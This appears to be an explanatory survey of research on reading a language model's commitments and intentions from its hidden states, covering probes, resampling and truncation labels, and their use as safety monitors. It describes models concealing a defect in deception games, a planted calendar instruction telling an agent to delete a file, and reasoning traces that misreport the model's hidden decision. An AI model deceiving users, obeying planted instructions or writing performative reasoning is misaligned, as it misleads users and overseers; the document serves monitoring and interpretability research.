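# Detecting commitment and intention from features in language model hidden states

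## What it means to look for a commitment or an intention inside a language model

A language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time. Before each piece appears, the model computes many intermediate numbers, and researchers who run a model on their own machines can record all of them. Detecting commitment and intention means trying to work out from those numbers what a model has settled on, what it plans to write or what it is about to do, before the visible text shows it.

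Much of the interest comes from safety. A model with access to tools can send an email or delete a file, and Sinha (2026) points out in *Exposure Is Not Commitment* that a monitor is of limited use if it detects the danger only after the email has gone out. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) warns that the chain of thought, the reasoning many models write out before they answer, often misreports the processes behind the answer and leaves much of them out. Methods that examine a model's internals instead share a premise, described in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), that the internals may contain safety-relevant information that is easier to read directly than to elicit through the model's behaviour.

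A decision is hard to identify in a model's internals because they carry traces of nearly everything in the prompt, and many of those traces accompany the decision without being the decision itself. In *The Point of No Return*, for example, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) have a model play the seller of a 2016 Ford F-150 with 134,200 miles on it and an asking price of $18,500. The prompt sets the goal of closing the sale at that price and includes a private list of defects, among them a serious oil leak that the buyer has not heard about. The buyer asks whether the seller has seen any oil spots underneath, and the model must choose whether to disclose or conceal the leak and write a reply. The prompt does not tell the model to lie, and it can lead to an honest reply on one run and a deceptive one on the next.

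### From tokens to a score

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, and another network transforms each vector separately. The layer adds its results to the vector it received, and this running total, called the residual stream, can carry information from an early layer to a late one. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, two runs of the same car sale can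 end differently.

A hidden state, or activation, is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. Sinha's main experiments use Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, so a 500-token prompt produces 14,000 hidden states before the model generates any text. Researchers have to choose which ones to examine. They often use the last token before a decision, because attention can bring in information from all the earlier tokens by that point.

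A direction is another vector of the same length, like an arrow in the space of possible hidden states. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results measures how far the hidden state points along the direction. For example, with three numbers instead of thousands, a hidden state of (2, −1, 3) and a direction of (0.6, 0, 0.8) give 1.2 + 0 + 2.4 = 3.6. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes detectors for hidden backdoors in models that use this projection onto one direction as their score. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states with known labels. The simplest kind learns one direction and a cut-off.

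Researchers mostly judge a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose a researcher runs the car sale five times and records the probe's score just before each reply. The model conceals the leak in two runs, which score 0.9 and 0.4, and discloses it in three, which score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing every concealing run with every disclosing run makes six pairs. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the concealing run scores higher, with a tie counting as half. The run at 0.9 scores higher than all three disclosing runs, and the run at 0.4 scores higher than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

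AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot be used to choose the alarm threshold. It also depends heavily on which runs the concealing runs are compared with. If the three disclosing runs are replaced with sales of trucks that have no defect, scoring 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the same probe scores both concealing runs above every comparison run, and its AUROC is 1. This could be entirely because the prompts for the concealing runs mention a leak and the others don't.

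### Five readings of one score

Suppose the probe gives a high score just before the model answers the buyer. The simplest explanation is that the text is about an oil leak. A feature that tracks the concept of an oil leak would score just as high on a repair manual.

The text may also contain somebody else's intention. For example, the buyer might recall a dealer who once hid a leak from him. Experiments on tool-using models usually involve someone else's intention too. In one of Sinha's, a user asks when the next yoga class is, and the calendar contains an attacker's instruction to delete a file. The attacker's intention is in the context whether or not the model follows the instruction.

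The score may instead be a forecast. A serious defect, a goal of closing the sale and a direct question could together make concealment likely. A feature that tracks those circumstances would predict concealment fairly well, even while the model could still disclose the defect.

Commitment is a narrower condition. A model is committed to an outcome when nearly all continuations from the current point lead to it. Researchers can estimate this by resampling, which means restarting the model many times from the same point. If 49 of 50 continuations conceal the leak, the model is committed to concealing it, whereas 35 of 50 would make concealment only likely. Because commitment is defined by behaviour alone, it can hold for uninteresting reasons. For example, once a reply has opened with "No, it's bone dry under there", the model may keep concealing the leak just because that is consistent with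 what it has already written.

An intention to conceal also requires an internal state that represents hiding the leak as a goal and helps cause the model to hide it. A model that overlooks the leak on its list and assures the buyer that the truck is dry may be committed to a false answer without intending to hide anything. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge this gap between giving a false answer and intending to conceal. Their labels are based on how the model's behavior compares with the facts of the game. In a maze game from the same collection, any advice that departs from the shortest path counts as deceptive, even if the model simply navigated badly.

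Four variants of the car sale distinguish these readings. For each variant, the table gives the score that an ideal detector for each reading would return just before the reply.

| What the detector tracks | No leak; buyer recalls a dealer who hid one | Leak; model discloses it | Leak; model hides it on purpose | Leak; model overlooks it and denies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The concept of an oil leak | high | high | high | high |
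| Another person's intention to hide a leak | high | low | low | low |
| Circumstances that make hiding likely | low | high | high | high |
| The model's commitment to a reply that hides the leak | low | low | high | high |
| The model's intention to hide the leak | low | low | high | low |

An experiment that compares deliberate concealment of a leak only with sales of trucks in good condition, where nobody mentions a leak, cannot show whether a feature tracks the concept, the circumstances, the commitment or the intention. A feature that tracks any of the four would reach an AUROC of 1. Adding runs in which the model discloses the leak rules out the concept and the circumstances. Separating commitment from intention requires runs in which the model overlooked the leak, and these are hard to collect because somebody has to establish that it was an oversight.

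### Concepts, attitudes and plans

Chalmers has terms for that last distinction. He separates concepts, such as *war*, from propositions, such as *a war has begun*, and separates both from attitudes to propositions, such as believing, wanting, supposing or intending. Suppose a direction gives high scores to hidden states whenever war comes up, whether in news reports, novels or history essays. If it gives a high score while a model advises a government, the concept is active, but the model might be representing that a war has started, that nobody must start one, or that one would follow if a border closed. Chalmers makes the same point with *kill* and *humans*, since both concepts are active in an order to kill humans and in a prohibition on it. Identifying the proposition still doesn't identify the attitude, and a system that believes a war has broken out is in a very different state from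 one that has a war as its goal.

A detector only needs to find an intention in a thin sense that does not require a mind. Chalmers uses such notions to answer the objection that a program has no beliefs or goals. For example, we can say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70 without claiming that it has a mental life.

Theories of what gives an internal state its content help explain why finding a commitment or an intention is still hard. Many of them rely on two principles: the information principle, that a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, and the use principle, that what a state represents depends on what it makes the system do. Probes rely on the information principle, and training them requires examples with known answers. These are easy to get for a board game, where anyone can check whether a black tile is on a given square.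 There is no comparable record of a model's goals, and Chalmers concludes that probing does not obviously extend to them. He sees a similar gap for sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into many directions without labels and are better suited to finding concepts. A researcher training a probe for intention therefore has to use a substitute label. The obvious choice is what the model went on to do, which fits commitment better than intention.

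Philosophers of action ask what an intention adds to a desire in people. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) answers that intentions are typically parts of plans, which people settle in advance and use to coordinate what they do later. Someone can want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing there is time for only one, but it would be irrational to intend both. On Bratman's account, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), even the strongest desire can fall short of an intention because it need not involve a commitment to act. An intention controls conduct, tends to persist without being reconsidered, and leads to further reasoning about how to carry it out.

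Expecting something also differs from intending it. A person can believe that he is about to trip over a step without intending to, and he can foresee a side effect of his action without intending it. In a case discussed in the encyclopedia, a man whose job is to pump water into a house keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. He foresees the harm but does not intend it. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, applied Bratman's account to artificial agents by specifying when an agent may drop a goal.

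Commitment in Bratman's sense is therefore an attitude of the agent, whereas the commitment that resampling measures is a statistic over continuations. In the car sale, one could be present without the other. If the model intends to hide the leak, it should keep trying to hide it beyond a single question, so one would expect some deflection when the buyer asks to look underneath. A model that gave a false answer without that intention might agree at once.

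### Four tests

Given a feature with a good AUROC, four tests bear on whether it isolates the signal that its makers intended:

1. It works in settings on which nobody trained it.
2. It predicts better than a text baseline, a classifier that sees only the visible words.
3. It stays low when the situation is present and the model does not make the choice.
4. Changing it changes what the model does.

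Testing a probe in new settings guards against features that track the topic. A probe trained only on car sales, for example, may have learned the vocabulary of engines. Merrill and Srivastava train their detectors on four kinds of game and test them on a fifth. A detector that has not been trained on the card game, for instance, has to recognise when a player is moving towards a bluff about which cards they have put down. A detector that responds to talk of oil leaks should fail this test, but one that tracks incentives might well pass, since deception is useful in all five games.

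A probe should be compared with a classifier that uses only the text, because hidden states are computed from the text and the probe may only be detecting which words appear in it. Sinha trained probes to predict whether a model would carry out an attacker's planted instruction, and the best one reached an AUROC of 0.853. A classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the prompt reached 0.855. A cruder word-based classifier reached 0.793, and a comparison with that one alone would have suggested that the hidden states added information beyond the text. The near-tie with the stronger classifier doesn't prove that the hidden states lack a signal of commitment or intention, but it gives no reason to think the probe detected more than the words already reveal.

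Sinha also shows why it matters to include cases where the model does not make the choice. He uses "exposure" to mean that an attack, such as the planted instruction, is in the context, whether or not the model complies. His first probe, trained on unsafe runs against all others, raised an alarm before all 141 unsafe actions, but it also raised one in all 99 runs in which the model met the planted instruction and did not carry it out. In the car sale, the matching control is a run in which the leak is on the list and the goal is still to close the deal, but the model replies honestly. Sinha notes that developers typically validate monitors of this kind by comparing attacked with clean cases, which leaves out this kind of control.

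A feature could pass all of these tests and still be a by-product of the decision. Probes show what researchers can decode from a hidden state, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* stresses that the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations directly. In patching, they replace an activation in one run with the activation from another run; in steering, they add a direction to the hidden states while the model writes. Chalmers cites a network that learned Othello. When researchers changed its hidden states so that the pattern for a black tile on one square became the pattern for a white tile, the network's moves changed accordingly. If a concealment feature affects the model's decision in the car sale, weakening that feature should make the model disclose the leak more often, while its replies stay coherent.

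Interventions need controls because a push in a random direction can also disturb behaviour, and erasing the concept of an oil leak would also change the answer to the buyer. Interventions also don't rule out the case where the leak was overlooked. A feature that helped to produce false denials would pass this test whether or not anything in the model represented hiding the leak as the aim.

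## How researchers label the moment a model commits

Researchers can't identify a commitment just by inspecting a list of activations, so to train a detector they must first establish by other means where in its reasoning the model settled on an outcome. Most deception datasets lack this information because they label a finished reply as honest or deceptive without identifying which of the fifty or so sentences before it settled the outcome. Three methods published in 2026 try to locate the commitment using a model's behaviour or its output probabilities, and they can place it at quite different points in the same text.

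### Resampling after a sentence

Merrill and Srivastava call their method counterfactual localization. They run a model repeatedly from one prompt, such as the car sale, until they have both an honest run and a deceptive one, and they keep one of each. They then split the reasoning into sentences. To find out how things stood after sentence k, they keep the text up to the end of that sentence, discard the rest and have the model write 50 new continuations. The rules of the game determine which continuations count as deceptive. The deception rate after sentence k, and the change that sentence k makes to it, are:

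p(k) = (continuations that end in deception) / 50

Δ(k) = p(k) − p(k − 1)

Suppose the seller conceals the leak in 9 of 50 continuations generated after its eleventh sentence of reasoning, and in 33 of 50 generated after its twelfth. The rate goes from 0.18 to 0.66, so Δ is 0.48. Merrill and Srivastava call any sentence with a Δ above 0.3 a deceptive commitment juncture, and any sentence with a Δ below −0.3 an honest one. The label depends only on the change in rate, so the sentence need not be false or mention the buyer.

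Reasoning traces in their collection average between 43 and 70 sentences, and testing every sentence could take 3,500 continuations for a single trace, so they test only some of them. A binary search first looks for the point where deception becomes more likely than honesty. It tests a sentence near the middle, then moves earlier if the deception rate there is above 0.5 and later if it isn't. The search then takes the two neighbouring test points with the largest rise between them, tests the midpoint, and repeats this for eight rounds. It ends with 14 or 15 tested points per trace, most of them close to the steepest rise. The work still took about 24 graphics processors six weeks. This method works best when the rate crosses 0.5 only once. If the rate rises above 0.5, falls below it and rises again, the search could find either rise. It can also miss a rise and fall that happen between two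 tested points.

The threshold of 0.3 is based on sampling noise. A rate estimated from 50 continuations has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/50), which reaches its maximum of about 0.071 when p is 0.5. The difference between two such rates then has a standard error of √(0.071² + 0.071²), or about 0.10, so a change of 0.3 is about three standard errors. Noise alone would produce a rise that large in roughly one comparison in a thousand. With 14 comparisons per trace, it could create a false deceptive juncture in perhaps 1 or 2% of traces at worst.

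Merrill and Srivastava also checked whether 50 continuations were enough. For 100 short traces from the card game, they generated 100 continuations after every sentence, then drew smaller samples from that pool. With samples of 50, 94.4% of the large jumps were within one sentence of their position in the full pool, compared with 74.0% for samples of 10. The 94.4% figure is somewhat inflated because each sample of 50 is half of the pool it is compared with.

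The rates also depend on the sampling settings. A lower temperature makes sampling favour likely tokens more strongly, so the continuations become more alike. Merrill and Srivastava give the temperature as 0.7 in one place and 0.5 in another, which matters for reproducing their labels.

### Five games with a known truth

This method required judging 94.1 million continuations, too many for human readers, so Merrill and Srivastava built five games in which the model has private information. A program with access to the full game state assigns the label.

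| Game | The model's private information | Action labelled deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | The cards in its hand | Playing a face-down card that does not match the claimed rank |
| Maze Guide | The full map | Recommending a direction that is not on a shortest path |
| Investment Advisor | Each product's return, volatility and commission | Recommending the product with the highest commission, lowest return and highest volatility |
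| Car Sales | The list of defects | Choosing to conceal the defect the buyer asks about |
| Offer Negotiation | Its real alternatives to the job offer | Rejecting the offer while claiming to have a better one |

Some of these actions are better evidence of intent than others. In the car sale, the model selects an option named CONCEAL_ISSUE, which is hard to do by accident. In one round of the investment game, a structured note pays the adviser $3,500 and has an expected return of 0.15%, while a bond pays the adviser $120 and has an expected return of 0.35%. Recommending the note looks self-serving, but a model that recommended it because it misread the table would get the same label.

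The maze game has the weakest link to intent. Honest navigation errors are probably rare, because the prompt gives the guide the shortest directions. But the prompt also tells the guide to maximise its earnings by keeping the explorer in the maze longer, and the guide's only move is to recommend a direction. Merrill and Srivastava stress that they never prompt for deception, but in this game a model can hardly pursue its assigned goal without recommending bad directions. A commitment to deceive is therefore hard to distinguish from a commitment to follow instructions.

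### How often junctures occur

The collection covers four models that write out their reasoning. Three are "R1-Distill" models, smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and the fourth is OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Each model produced about 2,500 honest and 2,500 deceptive traces per game, for a total of 100,000 across all models and games. In the table, "position" is how far through the reasoning the first juncture falls on average.

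| Model | Deceptive traces with a deceptive juncture | Position | Honest traces with an honest juncture | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 21.2% | 67.0% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% | 66.8% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% | 52.5% |

For three of the four models, most deceptive traces contain no deceptive juncture. The model may still have been committed in these traces, because a juncture is a change in the deception rate and commitment is a high rate. If 45 of 50 continuations are already deceptive before the model starts to reason, the rate can rise by only 0.1 unless it falls first. Such a model would show few deceptive junctures, but it would show many honest ones, because the rate would have to drop sharply for it to end up honest. GPT-OSS-20B fits this pattern. So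 does R1-Distill Qwen-14B in the job negotiation, where 63.7% of honest traces contain an honest juncture. Only 2.0% of its deceptive traces there contain a deceptive one, a share no larger than noise might produce.

A gradual rise in the deception rate would also produce no juncture, and gradual rises may be common, since about two thirds of the changes larger than 0.1 are smaller than 0.2. A sentence that raises the rate from 0.10 to 0.45 does count as a juncture, even though the model is still more likely to be honest than deceptive. A detector trained on these labels therefore learns to recognise turning points, and it could miss a run in which the model was set on deception from the start.

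Merrill and Srivastava tested the labels on people in two studies, each with 100 examples and five paid online workers per example. In one study, workers read a model's reasoning, cut off just before or just after the juncture, and predicted what the model would do. The share of examples in which most workers predicted deception rose from 26.1% to 78.7% once the juncture was included. Because every example ended in deception, the study could not measure how often such sentences lead readers to wrongly predict deception.

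In the other study, workers saw the whole reasoning block and marked the earliest sentence at which the decision became clear. They found no clear decision in 34.2% of responses. When a majority agreed on a sentence, that sentence matched the detected juncture 96.8% of the time. Individual workers agreed with the method less often, at rates from 63.0% for GPT-OSS-20B to 88.4% for R1-Distill Llama-8B.

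This is good evidence that many junctures are real events in the reasoning and not accidents of sampling. It also means that they are often visible in the text. One juncture in the card game begins "Putting it all together, I think the best course of action is". A detector that raises an alarm at the end of such a sentence does so before the action, but a person reading along would have noticed at the same time. It is therefore especially important to compare detectors trained on junctures with a text baseline.

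### Forcing an early answer

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, work with maths, logic and science questions, and look at what a model would answer if it had to stop reasoning immediately. They cut the reasoning after sentence i, insert the marker that ends it, add the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and let the model fill in its likeliest answer. The model's confidence at that point, pᵢ, is the probability of the likeliest first token of the answer. With no reasoning at all the confidence is p₀, and with the full reasoning it is pₙ. A threshold halfway between the two,

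τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀),

sorts every sentence into one of three stages:

- **No guess:** pᵢ is at or below τ.
- **Mid-guess:** pᵢ is above τ, but the answer differs from the one the model gives after its full reasoning.
- **Final guess:** pᵢ is above τ and the answer is the same as the one after full reasoning.

The commitment boundary is the sentence i with the largest rise in confidence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. Confidence is measured against the model's own final answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

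In a hypothetical trace of six sentences, p₀ = 0.20 and pₙ = 0.96, so τ is 0.58. The confidence after each sentence is 0.25, 0.62, 0.40, 0.45, 0.94 and 0.96, and the forced answer is 14 after the second sentence and 18 after the last two. The second sentence is therefore a mid-guess, the fifth and sixth are final guesses, and the others are no guess. The largest rise in confidence, 0.49, is at the fifth sentence, so that is the boundary. If the confidence after the second sentence had been 0.75, the largest rise would have been 0.50, and the formula would have placed the boundary there, at a guess the model later abandoned. However, when Scalena and colleagues checked a set of competition maths problems, AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B reproduced its final answer from the text up to the boundary in every trace they kept.

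The boundary is the largest rise in confidence in a trace, so every trace has one, whereas a trace may have no juncture because a juncture must exceed a fixed size. In 3,119 traces from GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, which suggests that the boundary marks a real event. Confidence was usually near its starting or final level, with few values in between.

The boundary's position depends mainly on the model. Gemma 4 26B reached it after 13 to 23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the task, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43 to 68%. After the boundary, the models kept writing as though they were still undecided. Around 12% of the sentences in Qwen3-14B's reasoning begin with "but", and the rate is similar before and after the boundary, so expressions of doubt would be a poor label for whether the model has committed.

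Scalena and colleagues describe the reasoning after the boundary as epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. To test this, they shifted a random share of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on the AIME problems by up to 5 in either direction. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after it. When they altered half of the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 27% of runs for changes before the boundary and 72% for changes after it.

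The gap is large, but the two conditions differ in more than which numbers were altered. When the later numbers were altered, the model still had the entire original first part, which was enough to produce the answer by itself, whereas when the earlier numbers were altered, it had only the altered first part and none of the later text. Nobody tested an altered beginning with the original ending, which would show whether the later sentences can repair an error. When half of the later numbers were wrong, the answer changed in 28% of runs, so a model's answer can still change after it has passed the boundary.

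Scalena and colleagues found the sharp boundary on questions where reasoning makes a large difference, and it may be less sharp elsewhere. They dropped questions that the model could answer without reasoning, and traces in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. They also dropped traces in which a different answer began with the same token as the final one, since confidence in "420" could otherwise be mistaken for confidence in "49". This filter removed 57% of Gemma's traces on AIME.

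### Scoring the possible answers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, neither resample nor generate a forced answer. They fix a set of possible answers, list the wordings that count as each one, and compute how likely the model is to write each wording next. They call this a finite-answer theory because it defines commitment only relative to that fixed set. The score of a wording is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and if an answer has several wordings, their probabilities are added before taking the logarithm. For a yes-or-no question, everything comes down to one number:

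δ = S(yes) − S(no)

The probability of "yes", counting only the two answers, is then 1/(1 + e^(−δ)). Suppose that halfway through a calculation, the model has a one in a million chance of writing "Verdict: yes" next and a one in ten million chance of writing "Verdict: no". It will almost certainly write neither, but "yes" is ten times as likely as "no", so δ is about 2.3 and the probability of "yes" is 91%.

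The commitment time is the first token at which |δ| is at least 2 (88% confidence) and the model's eventual answer is ahead and stays ahead until it appears. The answer appears when a parser, a small program that looks for the verdict line, can read it. Zhang and colleagues call the number of tokens between commitment and the answer's appearance the "lead".

Researchers had Qwen3-4B fill in short templates, most of which asked whether the sum of four numbers is even. The average lead was 17 to 20 tokens on these questions and 31 tokens on a task that compared two sums. In a second set of runs with stricter formatting, the lead was 3.5 to 4.7 tokens on the even-sum questions and 13.7 tokens on the comparison task.

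These leads are less impressive than they sound because, in the standard template, the fourth line states whether the total is odd or even and the fifth gives the verdict. A reader who sees "even" on the fourth line can infer the verdict before the parser detects it. If the stricter templates keep that line, a lead of four tokens may be little more than the distance from "even" to "yes". The comparison task is more informative in another respect, because the model sometimes got it wrong. In 8 of the 10 wrong runs, δ settled on the wrong answer before the model wrote it, by 19 tokens on average. The measure tracks the answer the model is going to give rather than the correct one, as a label for commitment should.

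The definition also relies on hindsight, because the lead could switch again at any point before the answer appears. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that a monitor could apply live, which was to stop as soon as δ reached 2 in absolute value and had favoured the same answer for three tokens. On the even-or-odd questions, the answer favoured at that point matched the final one only 51 or 52% of the time, which is about chance. They also tuned rules on other runs that waited until the model was a set fraction of the way through its response, and these were right in 90 to 100% of held-out runs. A detector built on this definition can therefore use labels that look precise in hindsight but that no simple rule could have assigned at the time.

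### Where the labels part ways

Resampling lets the model continue reasoning, while truncation forces it to answer immediately, so the two methods can disagree in either direction. If a model solves a maths problem in 49 of 50 attempts, resampling would label it as committed to the right answer from the first sentence, before it has calculated anything. Forced to answer at that point, it might produce nonsense, which the truncation method would count as no guess. The opposite could happen in the car sale. Halfway through its reasoning, a model forced to answer might conceal the leak, yet in most continuations it might go on to consider the buyer's safety and disclose the leak. Commitment depends on where the continuations lead, so only resampling measures it. The truncation method measures whether an answer is available and how confident the model is in it.

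Forcing an answer is also an intervention. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the added words push the model to commit when it might have kept deliberating, and that their conclusions concern only the answer it would give under that pressure. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies a similar cut to arithmetic and does not count a continuation as an answer if the model resumes its calculation. It also distinguishes between whether the model can give the correct answer when asked at a certain point and whether it still gives that answer at every later point tested. For example, a model might answer correctly after the fourth sentence, fail to do so after the fifth, and answer correctly every time only from the ninth onward.

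Scoring a fixed set of answers avoids generating any text, but the result depends on the chosen words. When Zhang and colleagues scored the words "yes" and "no" instead of the full verdict line, the higher-scoring answer differed at up to 11% of the positions they checked. They also point out that if a model always picks its most likely token, restarting it midway through its own earlier text reproduces the same ending every time, so the unchanged answer is not evidence of commitment. Merrill and Srivastava avoid this problem by sampling tokens at random, and Scalena and colleagues avoid it by adding words that were not in the original run.

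For models that act, the choice of label determines how much warning a detector could give. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracks 1,004 decisions among four possible actions through the reasoning that precedes them. In 37.0% of these decisions, the agent committed before its reasoning first mentioned an action as a choice, so in most cases a clue appeared in the text at least as early as the commitment. Even at points where the agent gave its eventual action a probability above 0.9, it later switched its preference at least once in 8.9% of cases.

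## Probes that read a coming answer from hidden states

Truncation locates a commitment by making the model answer again after every sentence, which is too slow for a monitor that has to keep up with the model. A probe uses hidden states the model already computes, so once researchers have trained it on labelled examples, running it takes very little extra compute.

### Building a probe

Researchers choose a layer and a token, run the model on many questions and save the hidden state h at that point in each run. They give each hidden state a label y, for example 1 if the model had committed to its answer and 0 if it hadn't. Then they fit a logistic regression, which turns a hidden state into a probability p:

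p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

The vector w is the probe's direction, and the number b moves the cut-off. In the first section, the hidden state (2, −1, 3) scored 3.6 on the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). If b is −3, then p is 1/(1 + e^(−0.6)), or about 65%. Training searches for the w and b that minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The sum grows when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label. The last term penalises large weights, which matters because researchers often have fewer labelled examples than there are numbers in a hidden state. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) describes each answer with 24,576 numbers. With that many weights and at most a few thousand answers, a probe can fit almost any labels, even random ones, so Kirin compresses the vectors before fitting and chooses the penalty strength λ by cross-validation.

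Accuracy on the training data is therefore almost uninformative, and the probe needs to be tested on questions that are not in the training set. If one answer to a question is in the training set and another is in the test set, the probe can do well by recognising the question. Kirin made this kind of mistake in an earlier paper, where closely related examples appeared in both the training and test sets and inflated the results.

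### Pooling over several sentences

A probe that reads the hidden state of only one token can miss a coming answer that a probe reading many tokens finds. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, to predict which of four options the model would eventually choose, and tested them at every point in the reasoning. A linear probe on one token was right 31.85% of the time, when chance was about 28%. An attention probe, which combines the hidden states of many tokens, was right 87.98% of the time. Apparently the coming answer is readable only at some tokens, and a probe has to find them.

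The version that Scalena and colleagues use takes the hidden state at the end of each sentence and looks back over a window of recent sentences. For the current sentence i, it gives each sentence j in the window a weight and adds up the results:

aᵢⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · hₖ)

cᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V hⱼ

Training sets the vector q, which determines how much weight each sentence gets, and the matrix V, which determines what information the probe takes from each sentence. If q gives three sentences scores of 0, 0 and 2, their weights are about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, so the third contributes most to the sum. The probe concatenates cᵢ with a transformed copy of the current hidden state, sets negative entries to zero and converts the result into probabilities for the three stages from the truncation labels (no guess, mid-guess and final guess). It uses no later text, so it can run while the model is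 writing.

The probe that Scalena and colleagues use sets negative entries to zero, which is a nonlinear step, so it is a small neural network, although they describe the stages as linearly decodable. Its success does not show that a single direction marks commitment.

### Detecting the commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues trained their probes only on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems, with separate questions for training and testing. They applied the same probes to the harder maths of AIME 2025, the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond. The ranges in the table run from the lowest to the highest result on those three sets. "Exact" means the alarm came at the boundary sentence, and "delay" is the median distance from the boundary to the alarm as a share of the trace.

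| Model and test set | Detected | Early | Missed | Exact | Delay | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, MATH-500 | 92% | 6% | 0% | 27% | 9% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, other sets | 69–97% | 3–20% | 0% | 20–23% | 3–23% | 6–35% |
| Gemma 4 26B, MATH-500 | 62% | 16% | 25% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemma 4 26B, other sets | 98–99% | 0% | 1–2% | 0–7% | 25–36% | 40–44% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 4% | 19% | 48% |
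| Qwen3-14B, other sets | 78–98% | 0–21% | 0–2% | 4–25% | 5–47% | 13–55% |

The detection rates look better than they are, because "detected" seems to mean any alarm at or after the boundary, however late. Scalena and colleagues define detection as an alarm within two steps after the boundary, but the delays seem too long for that. A delay of 25% of a trace fits within two sentences only if the trace has at most eight sentences, and GPT-OSS-20B often writes thousands of tokens on ZebraLogic. In their formula, the 2 is the number of sentences in a row that the probe must label "final guess" before it raises the alarm. Their appendix also supports the broader meaning, because the early, detected and missed shares there add up to about 100%, which leaves no room for alarms that came too late to count.

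A probe can score well on that measure while picking up little from the hidden states, because Gemma commits so early in its reasoning that an alarm that always went off halfway through would usually count as a detection. Exact hits, which are harder to get by luck, range from 0 to 27%. The probes are much better at detecting that a model has committed than at identifying when it did.

Gemma's results on MATH-500 are also inconsistent. The main results show 62% detected and 25% missed, while the appendix shows 95% detected and none missed for the configuration that Scalena and colleagues say they adopted. The 62% may be an error, since it would be odd for a probe to do so much worse on the dataset it was trained on than on three others.

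Stopping the model at the alarm is a fairer test, because the probe has to do better than a fixed rule. Scalena and colleagues cut the reasoning at the alarm, had the model answer, and compared the result with cuts at fixed points between 50% and 95% of the way through. On MATH-500, fixed cuts lowered accuracy from 80% to as low as 57%. Stopping at the first "final guess" label preserved 89% of the full accuracy and saved 39% of the tokens on average, with a median stopping point one sentence after the boundary. Waiting for five labels in a row preserved 98% of the accuracy and saved 26% of the tokens.

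The probes also did better than fixed cuts on the three unfamiliar datasets, so they detect something about the individual trace and not just how long reasoning usually takes. Accuracy fell most on ZebraLogic, from 97% to 86%, while token use fell by only 6%. These results are decent evidence on the first of the four tests, performance in new settings. There is no evidence on the second, because Scalena and colleagues did not compare the probes with a classifier that reads the text. A sentence that ends "so x = 18" could show any reader that the model has committed to an answer.

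### Answers that the text has not stated yet

Boppana and colleagues compare three predictions of the model's final choice at each point in its reasoning. One comes from their attention probe, one from forcing the model to answer, and one from a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which sees only the text so far. They use MMLU-Redux, whose multiple-choice questions mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, whose questions usually take several steps of reasoning.

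On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were already accurate when DeepSeek-R1 began to reason, and the reader became as accurate only later. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability above 90% as soon as the prompt ended, but the model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started close to chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe and the reader improved, and found a gap between their slopes of 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS-120B, with gaps of 0.435 and 0.227.

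Some researchers call reasoning performative when a model keeps deliberating in writing after its hidden states already strongly favour one answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports a similar mismatch across nine models and seven benchmarks, where hidden commitment matched the stated answer on only 61.9% of steps.

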